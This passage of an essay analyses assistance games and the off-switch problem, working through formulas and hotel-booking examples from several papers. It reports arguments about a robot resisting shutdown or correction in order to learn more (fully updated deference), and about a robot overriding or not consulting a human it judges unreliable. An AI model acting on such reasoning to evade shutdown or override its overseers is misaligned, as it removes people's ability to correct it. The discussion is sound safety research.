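### How quickly the incentive shrinks

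Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also plot Δ for a robot whose belief is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the human is rational and the mean μ is above 0, their result becomes:

Δ = σ·φ(μ/σ) − μ·Φ(−μ/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. For a mean of 1, the formula gives these values:

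| Standard deviation | Chance that the act is bad for her | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Under a bell curve, there is always some chance that the act is bad, so Δ is positive in every row, as Theorem 1 requires. But in the last row, asking isn't worthwhile if its drawbacks exceed about two millionths of what the robot expects to gain from the act, so the robot in effect never asks.

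Corollary 1 in the same paper states that a robot certain of U defers only if the human is perfectly rational. This follows from the general formula for Δ. If the human allows the act with probability π, Δ is −U(1 − π) when U is positive and Uπ when U is negative, so it is never above zero. (The paper swaps these two cases, which would make Δ zero or more for every human.) For example, a robot that is certain the act is worth 10 and thinks the human would allow it 99 times in 100 has a Δ of −10 × 0.01 = −0.1, so it does not defer. Even with a perfectly rational human, Δ is only zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer asking.

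Many machine-learning systems give a single best guess, and Corollary 1 applies to a robot that treats that guess as the truth. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, modify the game so that the robot first learns from a set of the human's past choices. In their example, an online shop's assistant must decide whether to refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back. They prove that if the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. This condition is not sufficient, since Rob represents its uncertainty as a range from −10 to 90 and still books.

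Overconfidence of this kind is common in real systems. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports on AI agents that estimated their own chances of success. In the worst case, an agent running on Google's Gemini estimated its success rate at 77 per cent after finishing its tasks, when the actual rate was 22 per cent. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best calibration, though they remained overconfident.

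This evidence is indirect, because the agents were judging whether they had done a task, not what their users wanted. Still, the numbers show how much such an error can distort an agent's estimate of the value of being checked. If an act is worth 10 when it succeeds and −10 when it fails, and a reviewer can always tell which it will be, the agent would put the benefit of a review, compared with going ahead, at 0.23 × 10 = 2.3, while the real benefit would be 7.8.

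### The right amount of doubt

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise against correcting a robot's overconfidence by making it as unsure as possible. They imagine a designer building a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how customers' preferences vary, and the robot will receive a noisy signal of what this customer wants. She could make the robot more deferential by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is.

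In the simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty was exactly what correct updating would give. Extra uncertainty made it more inclined to defer but less useful, and the loss of value was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

In an invented example, Rob has found four hotels, one worth 40 to Alice and the others worth −20 each. Her remark at breakfast points to the right one with probability 0.7. Rob can propose one hotel, and asking lowers the payoff by 1.

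| How Rob treats the remark | What Rob does | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| As certain | Books that hotel | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 20 = 22 |
| As 70 per cent reliable | Proposes that hotel | 0.7 × 40 − 1 = 27 |
| As worthless | Proposes one at random | 0.25 × 40 − 1 = 9 |

With ten hotels instead of four, the last figure falls to 3 and the others stay the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

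The underconfident Rob never books a hotel against Alice's wishes, so if control meant only the power to stop a machine, it would be as much under Alice's control as the well-calibrated Rob. But it tracks her reasons less well, because it responds only to her reasons against a hotel and ignores the evidence of her reasons for one.

### Fully updated deference

Even a well-calibrated robot becomes surer of what the human wants as it learns. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from her, it has no further reason to defer to her. Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference. The objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation.

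Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, illustrates the problem with a robot that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips and its programmer lunges for the off switch, so blue paperclips were apparently wrong. Fully achieving the true goal is worth 1. If the robot guesses between the two remaining goals, it can expect 0.5, and pursuing a half-and-half mixture also gives 0.5. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue the goal themselves and might achieve, say, 0.8. If it instead refuses to be switched off, finds out which goal is the true one and then achieves it in full, it gets 1. The prospect of learning the true goal later is therefore enough to make the robot resist now.

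Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation themselves. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the act's value only from the human's decision at the switch. If the robot had another source, it might gain by disabling the switch, consulting that source and then deciding whether to act.

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) give a numerical example of how the prospect of learning more can make a robot ignore an order to shut down. Their game lasts 100 rounds and has two possible acts, one worth −1 and the other worth 1 each time. The robot proposes the bad act, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game the robot would lose nothing by obeying, but with 99 rounds left it does better by skipping the round and then proposing the other act, which could earn up to 99.

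They fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. If she still tells it to shut down, the robot can infer that she does not want the other act either, and it has no reason to stay on. With the original switch, she had to use the same signal for two reasons, and the robot responded to the wrong one.

Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, replied to the objection in an exchange that Alexander published. He argued that the robot would begin with a weak prior and narrow it gradually. As long as it could still learn something, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every other goal zero probability. The human might object even to the robot staying to observe, for instance if it was blocking a railway line, so the robot would ask about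 that too unless it was sure that observing was harmless. Russell added that if the prior left out the true goal but included one that was 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops exploring when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also predict when this will happen and protect itself in advance. In his view, any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values even after all that evidence. A robot with a perfect rule would still not accept correction, though it would not need any.

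The hotel example supports Yudkowsky's point about when asking stops. Rob is only 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, yet a penalty of 1 for asking is enough to stop it. If Rob's belief were accurate, not asking would be better for Alice too, because the questions would leave her worse off on average. The harm comes from the belief being wrong. Alexander similarly concludes that the two men really disagree about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

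Russell's last argument depends on what "0.1 per cent different" means. If the two goals never differ by more than 0.1 per cent of the whole scale on any outcome, pursuing the wrong one loses at most 0.2 per cent of the scale. But the goals might instead match on 999 outcomes in 1,000 and differ greatly on the other one, and a robot searching for the best outcome could then pick that one.

### When to ask

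Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would never do anything she disliked, but it would be practically useless. If questions have a cost, the best robot will sometimes act without asking. For example, if Rob were *correct* to believe in a range from −10 to 90 and asked before every booking, he would spend 100 on questions over 100 bookings to save 50.

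Freedman and Gleave point out that such a robot would still shut down if told to. They suggest treating corrigibility, a machine's willingness to accept correction, as a matter of degree. Gleave thinks a robot that asks only when it is unsure may be preferable, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. The off-switch game obscures this possibility because it treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move, although they affect human control very differently. If Rob books without asking but Alice can still cancel, her reasons can change the outcome, but only if she notices the booking in time.

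*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Piatrashyn et al., 2026) describes a similar rule for language-model agents, in which the agent asks a clarifying question only if the information it expects to gain about the user's intent outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The paper also discusses when to hand a decision over to someone else. Waiting may show whether the agent needs help, but the agent may do something irreversible in the meantime, and handing over helps most before the agent has committed to a course of action.

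However, information gain is not the same as Δ. If Rob is certain that Alice wants a hotel, asking how much she wants it would be informative but wouldn't change what Rob does. A rule based on information gain alone could therefore use up her patience on such questions.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) also model the human's choice of when to oversee, since she cannot watch everything. At each step, an AI agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees. They choose at the same time, and she can correct the agent only if it asks and she is overseeing. In the main version, they share a reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe act and a small one for each question and each moment of oversight.

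In one test, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava on it. The penalty was 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Checking a single step therefore incurred a penalty of 0.2, which was worthwhile if the chance of a violation was above 0.4 per cent. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way, so her corrections were random safe moves. After training, the agent asked for help near the lava, the human oversaw it there, and violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero.

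Overman and Bayati then trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human. In one task, the agent had to give guests access to a smart lock, but the instructions didn't say who should have access or for how long. On tasks held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The result shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but because no real person took part, it doesn't show that people would oversee at the right moments.

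They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking cannot make the human worse off by doing so. This is true by definition when the two share a reward. A more informative version of the result covers cases where their interests differ. If the game's value to the human is always within δ of its value to the agent, and the agent gains more than 2δ by not asking, then the human gains too. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the designer estimates δ.

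Overman and Bayati's agent learns when to ask from a list of unsafe acts that someone wrote beforehand. They stress that it is not uncertain about preferences and does not try to learn them. Its decision to ask therefore tracks the reasons of whoever wrote the list, and the overseer's reasons matter only once it has asked. If she cares about something that is not on the list, the agent has no incentive to consult her about it, and in this game she cannot interrupt.

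### Learning a preference and noticing that it has changed

Most assistance games draw the preference parameter θ once and never change it, so the counterfactual test covers only cases where θ was different from the start. A robot that has learned θ correctly passes this test, because a different θ would have produced different evidence and so a different act. But the same robot can still do badly if the human changes her mind after it has learned what she wants.

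The office-supplies game can be repeated many times, with the human going first in each round. The odds that she prefers paperclips quadruple each time she makes two paperclips, reaching about a million to one after ten such rounds. If her preference then switches and she makes two staples every round, a robot that assumes θ is fixed treats each pair of staples as a mistake. It keeps making paperclips after each of the first nine pairs, makes fifty of each product after the tenth, and makes only staples after the eleventh.

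Now suppose the robot assumes a 5 per cent chance in every round that her preference has switched. It never becomes more than about 98 per cent sure that she prefers paperclips. It makes fifty of each after she makes two pairs of staples, and switches to staples after three. Allowing for change also partly answers the problem of fully updated deference, because the robot always has something left to learn. It therefore keeps some incentive to consult her, although the incentive may be too small to make asking worthwhile.

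In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues published *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which gives learning methods for a game in which θ can change every round. The human sees the current θ and acts. The robot sees only her action, responds, and then learns what reward they both received. The researchers compare the total reward over T rounds with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The human's policy maps each θ to an action, and the robot's policy maps each of her actions to a response.

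They guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of that benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds the shortfall would be 1,000, or 0.1 per round, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the game. The shortfall per round keeps shrinking as play continues. If the human and robot agree beforehand on a code in which a sequence of her actions tells the robot which policy to adopt, the shortfall grows only as about √T, which would be 100 over the same 10,000 rounds. No efficient method can guarantee a better percentage unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

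A guarantee of 63 per cent allows a lot of failure, but the approach is still interesting for tracking because the robot does not need to settle on a value of θ. It learns how to respond to each of the human's actions, so when her preference changes and she acts differently, its response can change in the same round.

The guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no similar guarantee is possible if preferences can depend on what the players have done. In one of their games, the human has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the players score 1 whenever the robot names the right preference. The best fixed pair of policies would be right at least two-thirds of the time. An opponent who chooses each preference after studying the play so far can keep the players from being right more than half the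 time, however long they practise. This is a worst case, since real people do not change their minds to frustrate an assistant, but their preferences do respond to what a machine does.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what a robot should do in that situation. In one example, a woman asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order her some. It is not obvious which request the assistant should follow.

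In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not want at first but would want once they had turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system judges each round by what Bob wants at the time, showing them loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in every later one, so converting him is the best policy over more than two rounds. Judging every round by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such ways of defining what the system should aim for. Each either can reward unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations.

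The system that changes what Bob wants is a problem for the tracking condition as well as for designers. Once Bob has changed, the system shows him conspiracy theories because he wants them, and if he did not want them, that would count against showing them. By the counterfactual test, the system responds to Bob's present reasons, even though it gave him those reasons.

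## A human whose answers can be wrong

In the hotel game, Alice always knows what is good for her, and Theorem 1 depends on that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a case where nobody would want the robot to defer, in which a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because if something were wrong with the car's driving, a toddler could hardly work out what it was, let alone respond sensibly.

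They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, an adult who sees the danger but cannot reach the switch is receptive to the reason for stopping but unable to react to it. Putting the switch within reach would solve that problem, but it would not give the toddler the receptivity it lacks.

### Mistakes when little is at stake

To study cases between Alice and the toddler, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple model of human error. A noisily rational human usually chooses the better option and errs more often when little is at stake. Her chance of letting an act go ahead when it is worth U to her is:

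π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β is the noise level. If β is 10, she approves a hotel worth 50 to her in 99 per cent of cases, one worth 10 in 73 per cent, and one worth −10 in 27 per cent. As β falls to zero she stops making mistakes, and as it grows her answer approaches a coin toss.

They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This allows them to use a standard result about normal distributions, which holds for any smooth function f with slope f′:

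E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)]

Putting π in place of f gives the expected value of deferring, which is μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′]. The deference incentive Δ is this value minus the value of the robot's best option without asking. If μ is positive, the robot would act, which is worth μ, so Δ is σ²·E[π′] − μ·(1 − E[π]). If μ is negative, the robot would do nothing, which is worth 0, so Δ is σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·E[π].

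In the first case, 1 − E[π] is the chance that the human stops an act the robot would have carried out. In the second, E[π] is the chance that she allows an act the robot would have dropped. Either way, she overrules the robot's best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this event C, for correction, and the two cases combine into their Theorem 2:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

(Their proof sketch matches the two cases to the wrong signs of μ, but the result is correct.)

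The first term is what the robot gains by deferring because the human's decision depends on U. In the hotel game, this gain was the covariance between Alice's decision and the value of the booking, and it equals σ²·E[π′] when the robot's belief about U is normally distributed. The second term is what the robot would lose by deferring if the human overruled it at random, independently of U.

The table shows both terms for a belief with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20.

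| Noise level β | Chance that she overrules the robot | First term | Second term | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 7.04 | 3.09 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 35% | 5.62 | 3.52 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 40% | 3.98 | 3.98 | 0 |
| 40 | 44% | 2.33 | 4.41 | −2.08 |

As the noise grows, she overrules the robot more often, but her decisions depend less on what is good for her. At a noise level of 20, she still approves a hotel worth 20 nearly three times in four, but asking her is no longer better than booking it without asking.

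Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the line where Δ changes sign. For a noisily rational human it has a simple formula, because the robot gains by deferring exactly when:

β < σ² / (2|μ|)

To see why, we can compare a good act worth U with a bad act worth −U when μ is positive. Under the robot's belief, the good act is e^(2μU/σ²) times as likely as the bad one. The human is e^(U/β) times as likely to stop the bad act as the good one. If β is σ²/(2μ), these two factors are equal, so she is as likely to stop a good act by mistake as to stop an equally bad one correctly, and the losses from her mistakes cancel the gains from her correct decisions to stop. The same reasoning works for a negative μ.

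Suppose the car's belief about the value of driving on to preschool has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The limit on β is then 0.2. Any toddler is far noisier than that, and so are most adults. Someone with a β of 0.2 chooses correctly more than 99 times in 100 even when only 1 is at stake, so a car this confident wouldn't leave the switch to a careful adult either. We readily accept the toddler example because of what we know about toddlers, but the formula depends just as much on the car's confidence.

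### The human's response to her own reasons

The slope π′ measures how much more likely the human becomes to approve an act as it gets better for her, and so how well she responds to her own reasons. If a robot learns about those reasons only from her answer, it can track them only as well as her answer does. A human who answers at random has a slope of zero, and nothing in the robot's design can make up for that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the average slope is negative, so that on balance she approves worse acts more readily, deferring is never the best choice.

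The average, E[π′], depends on the robot's belief as well as on the human. A perfectly rational Alice changes her answer only at U = 0, so her average slope depends on how much weight the robot gives to values close to 0. If the robot's belief has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, the average is about 0.018. If the standard deviation is 2, the average is less than 0.000001, although Alice is the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore call E[π′] only a loose measure of rationality. They point out that a human whose answer is nearly always the same also gives the robot little reason to ask.

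### When Rob has to carry out a wrong answer

Neth's second argument against guaranteed deference assumes a different kind of error, in which Alice's answer is wrong with a fixed probability ε, however much is at stake. Rob may mishear her over a bad connection. She may also lie about what she wants, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceive herself, and a better connection would not prevent either.

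Let G be the expected gain from good bookings and L the expected loss from bad ones, the same two quantities that determined Δ when Alice was always right. When Rob believes the hotel is worth between −40 and 60, G is 18 and L is 8. Booking at once is worth G − L. If Rob asks, Alice lets a good booking through with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so asking is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Asking is better than booking when:

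(1 − ε)G − εL > G − L, which simplifies to ε < L / (G + L)

The limit here is 8/26, or about 31 per cent. The same limit applies to a Rob that might process Alice's answer backwards, since it makes no difference which of them gets it wrong. For the more confident Rob, who believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

Alice may well be right about her own hotels more than 98.8 per cent of the time, but Neth argues that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, because we can always make Rob more confident. If Rob believes the hotel is worth between −1 and 99, the limit on Alice's error rate falls to 0.01 per cent. Neth also doubts that designers could solve the problem by making Rob ignore the possibility of misleading answers, because a robot needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks,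 such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Neth explains that this is compatible with Good's theorem, by which Rob should never expect to lose from free information. A deferring robot must obey the human's answer as well as learn it, so it gains information but loses the option of booking after the human says no.

With an error rate of 2 per cent, for example, the confident Rob expects 39.68 from deferring and 40 from booking. If it could listen to Alice and then decide for itself, it would book whatever she said and expect exactly 40, so listening would do no harm but would give her no influence. Even after a no, there is a 16 per cent chance she wanted the hotel, and the booking is still worth 2.76 on average.

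The limit on ε is the same for ignoring Alice's no as for refusing to ask her. A Rob that prefers not to give Alice a veto would therefore override her if it could.

Neth concludes that whether Rob should ask Alice now depends on Rob's prior. Suppose Alice's answers are wrong 5 per cent of the time and hotels are really worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. A Rob that believes this will ask and gain 16.7 on average. A Rob that believes the range is −10 to 90 will book without asking and gain 10 on average. Both know how often Alice is wrong and reason correctly from what they believe.

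The off-switch game was supposed to free designers from specifying exactly what people want, but Neth thinks it is presumably just as hard to specify the right prior over what they might want. The stakes can also be much higher than a hotel booking. In an example adapted from Russell, a robot considers a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough in the plan and has some doubt about our answers, it will go ahead without asking.

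### Whether to follow an unreliable answer

An obvious reply is that a robot *should not* always defer to someone who might be wrong. Neth accepts that this makes sense if the robot's prior is reasonable. The tracking condition also seems to support the reply, since a mistaken order may go against the reasons of the person who gave it.

This works for the toddler. The child's presses have almost nothing to do with whether the car should stop, so a working switch would interrupt journeys at random without making the car any more responsive to the child's reasons. The car may still need to respond to someone else, such as a parent who can stop it remotely.

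Suppose the confident Rob's belief is accurate and Alice's answers are wrong 5 per cent of the time. Asking has an expected value of 38.45 and booking has an expected value of 40, so Rob books without asking. But booking gives the right result only 90 per cent of the time, while asking would give it 95 per cent. If Alice disliked the hotel, asking would almost certainly prevent the booking, but Rob would book it if he didn't ask. Asking therefore tracks her reason better, even though its expected value is lower.

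The two differ because they weigh mistakes differently. A good hotel is worth 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so Rob accepts many bad bookings to avoid missing a few good ones. Alice might agree with that if someone explained it to her. But then Rob would be following her general policy about hotels, and the booking would no longer depend on what she thinks of this one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about how a robot would respond to being told to stop. Thorstad replies to theorems that seem to show that capable agents will resist shutdown, and compares such an agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on could end very badly, especially if people can also express how strongly they feel. An agent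 that cares about human preferences should take this into account, and may then prefer to shut down.

In the hotel example, the confident Rob will accept a no only if Alice is more than 81 times as likely to say it when the hotel is bad as when it is good, because 81 is the ratio of G to L. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the ratio for an ordinary no is only 49. An emphatic no might well exceed 81, since people rarely say "absolutely not" to something they want. But if Rob believes the hotel is worth between −1 and 99, the required ratio is 9,801, and even an emphatic no might fall short. Thorstad thinks that those who expect catastrophe need to show why agents would be so badly confused about what people want, or care so little about it. Neth's argument about priors shows how such confusion could arise, but it does not show that the confusion is likely.

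### Two kinds of mistake

Alice can make two different mistakes, rejecting a good hotel or approving a bad one. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) give each mistake its own probability. They object that the original analysis is not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and the original analysis allows the human to be irrational. They therefore treat an irrational human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite preferences. A random draw first sets the value of the act, and a second draw determines whether Alice maximises her real utility or its negative. If she maximises her real utility, she and the robot have the same goal; otherwise, they are direct opponents.

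They find that the robot's choice depends on five numbers, whatever the shape of its belief. These are the chance that the act is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. If she rejects good acts with probability ε₁ and approves bad ones with probability ε₂, deferring is worth (1 − ε₁)G − ε₂L. (The theorem as printed uses the probability that she is right about bad acts instead of the probability that she is wrong, but the last line of the proof has it correctly.) Deferring is better than acting at once when:

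ε₁·G < (1 − ε₂)·L

If the two error rates are equal, this gives the limit L/(G + L) again. If they differ, a confident robot has more reason to consult a supervisor who approves almost everything than one who is a little too cautious, which is rather worrying. If Alice never approves a bad hotel but sometimes turns down a good one, the confident Rob stops asking once she turns down more than about 1.2 per cent of the good ones. If she never turns down a good hotel but approves 99 out of 100 bad ones, he still gains slightly by asking, because her rare refusals are always right.

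Wängberg and colleagues' result assumes that how good or bad an act is has no effect on Alice's chance of judging it correctly, so it does not cover every kind of irrationality, although they present it as doing so. A noisily rational Alice mostly makes mistakes about hotels that hardly matter to her. With the belief from −10 to 90, Rob breaks even on asking her when β is about 6.6. She then rejects 5 per cent of the good hotels and approves 33 per cent of the bad ones, and is wrong about 8 per cent of the time overall. The five-number formula gives a loss from asking of about 1.7, but the true loss is zero. So whether an error rate of a few per cent rules out deference depends a great deal on which decisions she gets wrong.

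### Learning from choices that contain mistakes

In all these versions, the robot is given its starting belief. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead uses a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to a player without it, who then acts. In the paper's example, the human wants to make a good risotto, and her message is a list of comparisons between recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot works out her tastes from the list and finds a new recipe. It can then use the recipe, leave things as they are, or let her decide.

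The human makes mistakes because she cannot reliably tell apart two recipes she would like about equally. The model represents this by adding random noise to the value of each option, both in the list and in her final decision. As in the online-shop example, a robot defers to a human who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain about her tastes. Whether it is uncertain enough depends on the numbers, as in Theorem 2.

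They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, to test ways of estimating her tastes. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty all deferred in some cases, with fairly small differences between them. Designers may therefore get most of the benefit from a rough measure of uncertainty, which is encouraging because exact updating is hard.

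Benavoli and colleagues criticise the model used by Wängberg and colleagues because it describes an irrational human as trying to minimise her own utility, which is not how people make mistakes. The objection matters little in a single choice between two options, because the only possible mistake is to choose the worse one. The more important difference is that in the signalling game her mistakes also affect what the robot learns.

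Neth worried that people might mislead a robot for strategic reasons. In the signalling game, an honest message is best for the human, because the robot is trying to maximise her payoff, unless she knows in advance that she will make the wrong choice when the robot asks. In that case, she may do better by misleading it beforehand. The result also relies on the human and the robot sharing a payoff. Someone who does not believe that a robot is working for her may still have reasons to lie to it.

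Some apparent errors may not be errors. In a later paper, Benavoli and colleagues consider a human with two conflicting aims. Suppose Alice is choosing between a hotel near her sister and one near the beach, and neither is better overall. Philosophers call this reasons underdetermination. If she has to pick one, she may choose the first this week and the second next week. The robot will treat her change of answer as a mistake, which gives it less reason to consult her, and it may stop asking. Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting her say that she cannot rank the two.

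### Preference or mistake

All these models assume that the robot knows how the human makes mistakes. It may not know β or ε exactly, but it knows that she tends to choose what is good for her. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a robot could not learn this by watching her.

Suppose Rob proposes a hotel and Alice presses the switch. One hypothesis is that the hotel is worth −20 to her and that she chooses the better option 95 per cent of the time. Another is that it is worth 20 to her and that she chooses the *worse* option 95 per cent of the time. Both hypotheses give the press a probability of 0.95, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number and the ratio between them doesn't change. If Rob thought the first hypothesis was 99 times as likely before the press, it will still think so afterwards.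 If it thought the two were equally likely, it still won't be able to tell whether she wants the hotel.

More observations of Alice's choices would not distinguish the two hypotheses. Whatever she does, the second fits as well as the first if we reverse the value of every option and assume that she tends to pick the wrong one in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann state this in general terms. A person's "planner" is their name for the process that turns what she wants into what she does, including all her biases. Behaviour reveals only the combined result of the planner and the reward function. They prove in Theorem 1 that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. They also use an existing result about corrupted reward signals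 to conclude that, whatever the robot then does, some reward function would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not rule out such an absurd planner. Scientists routinely use this principle to reject absurd explanations that fit the data, by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward requires little more than two minus signs, so the hypothesis that Alice wants the opposite of what she chooses is about as simple as the sensible one.

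Some absurd explanations of Alice's behaviour may even be simpler than the true one. For example, she might want nothing and follow a fixed rule, or she might want exactly what she does at every moment and never make a mistake. Either explanation needs hardly any information beyond a description of her behaviour, while a realistic one would have to include all the details of her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected their willingness to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue, but do not prove, that such details make the true explanation more complex.

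Researchers already knew about other ambiguities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if we know exactly how a person's choices depend on her rewards, her behaviour does not fully determine those rewards. For example, we could add a bonus for reaching certain states and subtract it when she leaves them, without changing her behaviour. This ambiguity is fairly harmless in a fixed environment, because all the candidate rewards recommend the same behaviour. The hypothesis of a reversed Alice is much more dangerous, because a robot that accepted it would try to bring about what she least wants.

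Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they fall short of it, which it cannot learn from any amount of observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. People understand each other because they already share many of these assumptions, though not all. One study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

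The assumption may not need to be very strong for ordinary purposes. We can rule out the reversed Alice by assuming only that Alice chooses what is good for her more often than not. Most designers already assume more by treating people as noisily rational. But noisy rationality covers only random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many choices, and people also make the same mistake repeatedly.

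Suppose the toddler in the car does have a switch, and presses it because it lights up. The car models the child as noisily rational with a β of 10, and starts with equal probabilities that driving on is worth 20 or −20. Each press multiplies the odds in favour of stopping by about 7.4, so after five presses they are about 22,000 to one.

The reversed hypothesis also reveals a gap in the short, counterfactual definition of tracking. Suppose Rob is convinced that Alice always chooses the wrong thing, so it books every hotel she rejects and drops every one she approves. If she had liked a hotel she in fact disliked, her answer would have changed, and so would Rob's action. By the short definition, Rob tracks her reasons as closely as a robot that does what she wants. The definition therefore has to specify which way the behaviour should change, and a robot cannot find that out from Alice's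 behaviour alone.

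## A robot whose model of the human's preferences is wrong

The overconfident Rob knew what a bad hotel was but thought that bad hotels were rare. Other errors are harder to correct. A robot may have no way of representing something the human cares about, or it may treat something that counts against an act as a reason for it. Researchers call such a model misspecified. More evidence does not fix it, because updating cannot add a possibility that the model leaves out.

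Two papers from 2017 each examine one such error, in games where the human gives the robot orders. In the first paper, the robot's model of the human's preferences is missing a feature, and in the second, the robot's reward has the wrong sign.

### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistance game with many rounds. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot then chooses what to do. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot proposes an action and the human decides whether it goes ahead.

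Each act has numerical features, which for booking a hotel might be the hotel's comfort and price. The human's preference parameter θ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and an act's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The rounds are independent except that the robot keeps what it has learned from the human's orders.

Milli and colleagues compare a blindly obedient robot, which does whatever the human orders, with a robot that estimates her preference weights from all her orders so far and picks the act that scores best on that estimate. They measure obedience, which is the probability that the robot does what she ordered, and the autonomy advantage, A, which is the expected reward from what the robot does minus the expected reward from what she ordered. A blindly obedient robot has an A of zero by definition, so a robot can have a positive A only by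 sometimes disobeying.

Suppose Alice tells Rob every week to book either a comfortable hotel or a cheap one. She prefers comfort, and the right hotel is worth 10 more to her than the wrong one. Because she is in a hurry, she names the wrong hotel one time in ten. Rob knows this error rate but starts with no idea which hotel she prefers. It follows her first two orders. Even if the second contradicts the first, they cancel out as evidence, so Rob has no reason to overrule her.

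If the first two orders agree and the third differs, Rob overrules her. The chance that this happens and Rob is right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the chance that it happens and Rob is wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. A on the third order is therefore 10 × (0.081 − 0.009) = 0.72. In the long run, Rob becomes sure that she prefers comfort and overrules only the one order in ten that is a slip, so its obedience settles at 0.9 and A settles at 1.

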